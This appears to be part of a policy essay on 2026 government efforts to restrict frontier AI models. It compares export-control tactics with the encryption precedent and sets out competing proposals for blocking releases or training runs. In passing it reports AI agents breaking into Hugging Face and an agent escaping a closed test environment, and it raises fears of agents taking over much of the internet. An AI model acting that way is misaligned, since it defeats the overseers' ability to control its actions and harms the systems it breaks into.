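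The two industries also responded differently when officials wanted something in return. Much of the software industry refused to build key recovery into its products in exchange for easier exports, because customers wouldn't want it. Anthropic could give officials early access to its models without making the models less attractive to most buyers. Software companies lost some foreign sales by refusing, but Anthropic would have lost its main product just before it sold shares to the public. These differences make the 18 days a poor guide to the next order, which might concern a flaw that nobody can repair or a company that won't bargain.

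Officials also kept some control after June 30, over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5 and over the first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### Export controls as discipline

In October officials made clear that they considered the order a success. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and handled its relations with AI companies. When The Information, a technology news site, asked Michael whether export controls were a suitable way to keep companies in line, he said they were, according to Stan. He cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent.

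Michael also said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., so if Michael is right, Anthropic refused at about 3:20 or later, well after the 90-minute deadline that its side described. His account supports the view that officials were responding to the refusal as much as to the flaw.

Encryption is a mixed precedent for him. Officials used export licenses to influence what American companies built, since many firms sold the weak export version at home too. But the policy failed to make key recovery common, and two appeals courts treated encryption code as speech. Only the Sixth Circuit's ruling is still binding, in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

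A court might not extend that ruling to AI, because hardly anyone can read a model's weights the way people read source code, and a customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives neither. If a court did apply the Sixth Circuit's test, Commerce would have to show that its order directly reduced a real harm. Anthropic's finding that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws would make that harder to show.

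### What companies asked for after June

Anthropic ended its June 30 announcement by asking again for a law. It wanted "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers, and a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. The Institute for Law & AI, whose researcher Charlie Bullock had doubted that the order was legal, also called for legislation as soon as possible, because the order relied on powers that Congress had not designed for AI and that gave companies no due process.

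On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on an online forum. They had taken the bill from a 269-page discussion draft that was only seven weeks old. Trahan had written that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support the larger draft, so in her case Anthropic's warnings helped produce the kind of legislation the company wanted.

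On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was now speeding up AI development and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

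Amodei's plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination among companies were legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel.

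Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares.

On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommended measures similar to the embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Karpf's critics had nothing to enforce under the accord, because the companies had agreed to supervise themselves.

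### The requests of November 30

Part 2 of Amodei's essay, published on November 30, called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version, according to the investor newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

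The main change since June was that the government could block a training run inside a company, whereas Anthropic's June framework had concerned the release of models. Parekh describes the November plan as close to a license to train, because an agency could act when a model was too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but now preferred thresholds based on what a model can do. In the terms of the encryption case, computing power is a proxy for the danger, and a model's capabilities are closer to the danger itself.

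Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

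OpenAI wanted to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester looks at the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If the model gave the correct piece a probability of *p*₁ the first time, *p*₂ the second, and so on for *N* pieces, its perplexity is

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*), with *n* = *N*.

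A model that gave two correct pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity, like key length, is a single number that anyone with the same text and access to the model can check. But it measures the underlying model and doesn't account for the filters around it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so they should score about the same, although Anthropic sold one to the public and thought the other too dangerous to sell. A test that met OpenAI's demand for proof of safeguards would have to distinguish them. The memo also tied the first limit to whether people could still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure either.

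Other companies joined in the same week. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". In June, Anthropic had been almost alone in asking for a power to block models. Now its rivals wanted some limits too, although they did not agree that a government should enforce them.

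### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

His point about model families adds to the familiar complaint about small firms. Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million per model. A laboratory with one new model would pay $1 million. If a rule counted every adapted model as new, a software company that had adapted 300 models for 300 customers would pay $300 million, which would ruin it.

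A law with the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would avoid that result, because a business that customizes a small model would fall below the compute threshold. The objection would apply again if legislators lowered the thresholds or counted an adapted version of a frontier model as a new frontier model.

VandeHei and Allen raise the opposite worry, that safety advocates also see dangers in small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A law can't address those dangers without covering small models, which would impose the costs Sacks describes. In October, Michael had made a cruder version of the capture charge, describing companies that ask the government to stop them so that their rivals don't get there first. That motive would be strange for Anthropic in November, when it had just chosen on its own to delay work on its next model by six weeks.

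### No new law

By December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, the requests had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to VandeHei and Allen. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, also describes federal legislation as largely stalled, but expects it could move after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

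California and New York already require large developers to publish safety information, and Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The administration has been trying to restrict state AI laws, so this part of his request may be as hard to pass as the power to block models.

### Who could block a release

OpenAI had published its plan on June 2, eight days before Anthropic's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says the two plans differ most in what happens when a model fails its evaluation. Under OpenAI's plan, the independent evaluator could not block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one. The commentary adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work does not exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions to do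 the assessing, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

| Clause | OpenAI, June and November | Anthropic, June framework | Amodei, November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may block | The evaluator may not; the November memo names no enforcer | A government agency, by going to court | A government agency, for training runs as well as releases |
| On what evidence | The company's proof that its safeguards are sufficient | A listed violation, or a finding by the evaluator or developer of significant catastrophic risk | Tests by an agency or by testers it licenses |
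| Notice and appeal | No procedure in the November memo | A lawsuit, with fast court review | A defined administrative process |
| Expiry | Limits loosen as safety improves | Emergency measures lapse unless a court upholds them | The wait before using a new model for development ends after 60 to 90 days |

OpenAI's version requires the least government action, so it gives officials the least power to misuse. It also gives them no lawful way to stop a company that ignores the limits. Constantin notes that the memo does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. Voluntary limits can still work while every company fears the same danger, but the company that fears it least will be the first to test them.

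Anthropic's two proposals differ in who has to act first. The June framework resembled the *Freedman* safeguards that the Ninth Circuit applied to Bernstein's case. The agency would go to court, and emergency measures would have a time limit. In November Amodei asked for a defined administrative process, to prevent what he called arbitrary and secretive decisions. A defined process could still let the agency decide first and leave the developer to sue afterward, which would give up one of the strongest protections in the June framework.

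Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026) stresses how odd it is that Amodei is asking for more government power months after the administration went after his company. But in June the government used a power it already had, and refusing it a new one would leave that power in place.

### The June order under these clauses

The evidence clause would have changed the June order most. Under Anthropic's June framework, officials would have needed a listed violation or a finding of significant risk by the evaluator or the developer, so Amazon's report and the government's own assessment would not have been enough. Amodei's November principles would allow tests by a government agency, so the CAISI assessment Kessler described might have counted. A requirement to hold equally capable models to the same standards would have forced officials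 to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well, which might have shown within days whether the flaw was unusual.

Embedded evaluators could have helped even without the power to block. On June 12 officials had heard from Amazon, which had found the flaw, and from Anthropic, which was defending its product. An evaluator with an employee's access and no stake in the sale could have told them that afternoon what the safeguards were still stopping.

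An expiry date would have made little difference to Lutnick's order. Emergency orders that federal courts issue without notice to the other side expire within 14 days unless a judge extends them. Under the same limit, Lutnick's order would have lapsed on June 26, the day he made his first exemption, and Fable 5 would have returned four days earlier than Commerce allowed. A 30-day limit would have changed nothing. An expiry date is more useful against a control that officials don't want to lift. If the 40-bit limit of July 1992 had expired every two years, officials would have had to defend it in public in 1994, and again in 1996, after a French researcher had broken a 40-bit key in eight days.

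A right of appeal helps only companies that are willing to use it, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to negotiate even when it expects to win in court. A customer, rather than a developer, brought the lawsuit over the June order.

Anthropic's own framework would let officials bypass notice and prior court approval in an emergency. They could claim that a catastrophe was imminent, rely on classified evidence and restrict a model the same day. The expiry clause is the main check on such a claim, and it works only if legislators bar officials from renewing the measure when it lapses.

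Export law would be a broader way around a new AI statute. Commerce could still send another letter under its existing powers unless Congress made the new procedure the only way to restrict a model on these grounds. The encryption case shows how durable those older powers can be. The general law behind the Commerce Department's export rules lapsed in August 1994, but President Clinton kept the rules in force by declaring a national emergency. When commercial encryption moved to the Commerce list in 1996, its controls rested on that emergency power.

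Officials can also ask a company informally to limit a release. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June after such a request, which came with no letter, listed violation or deadline. A company can't appeal in these cases because the decision is officially its own. None of the proposals would prevent informal requests, although a company could refuse them more safely if it had a fair procedure to fall back on.
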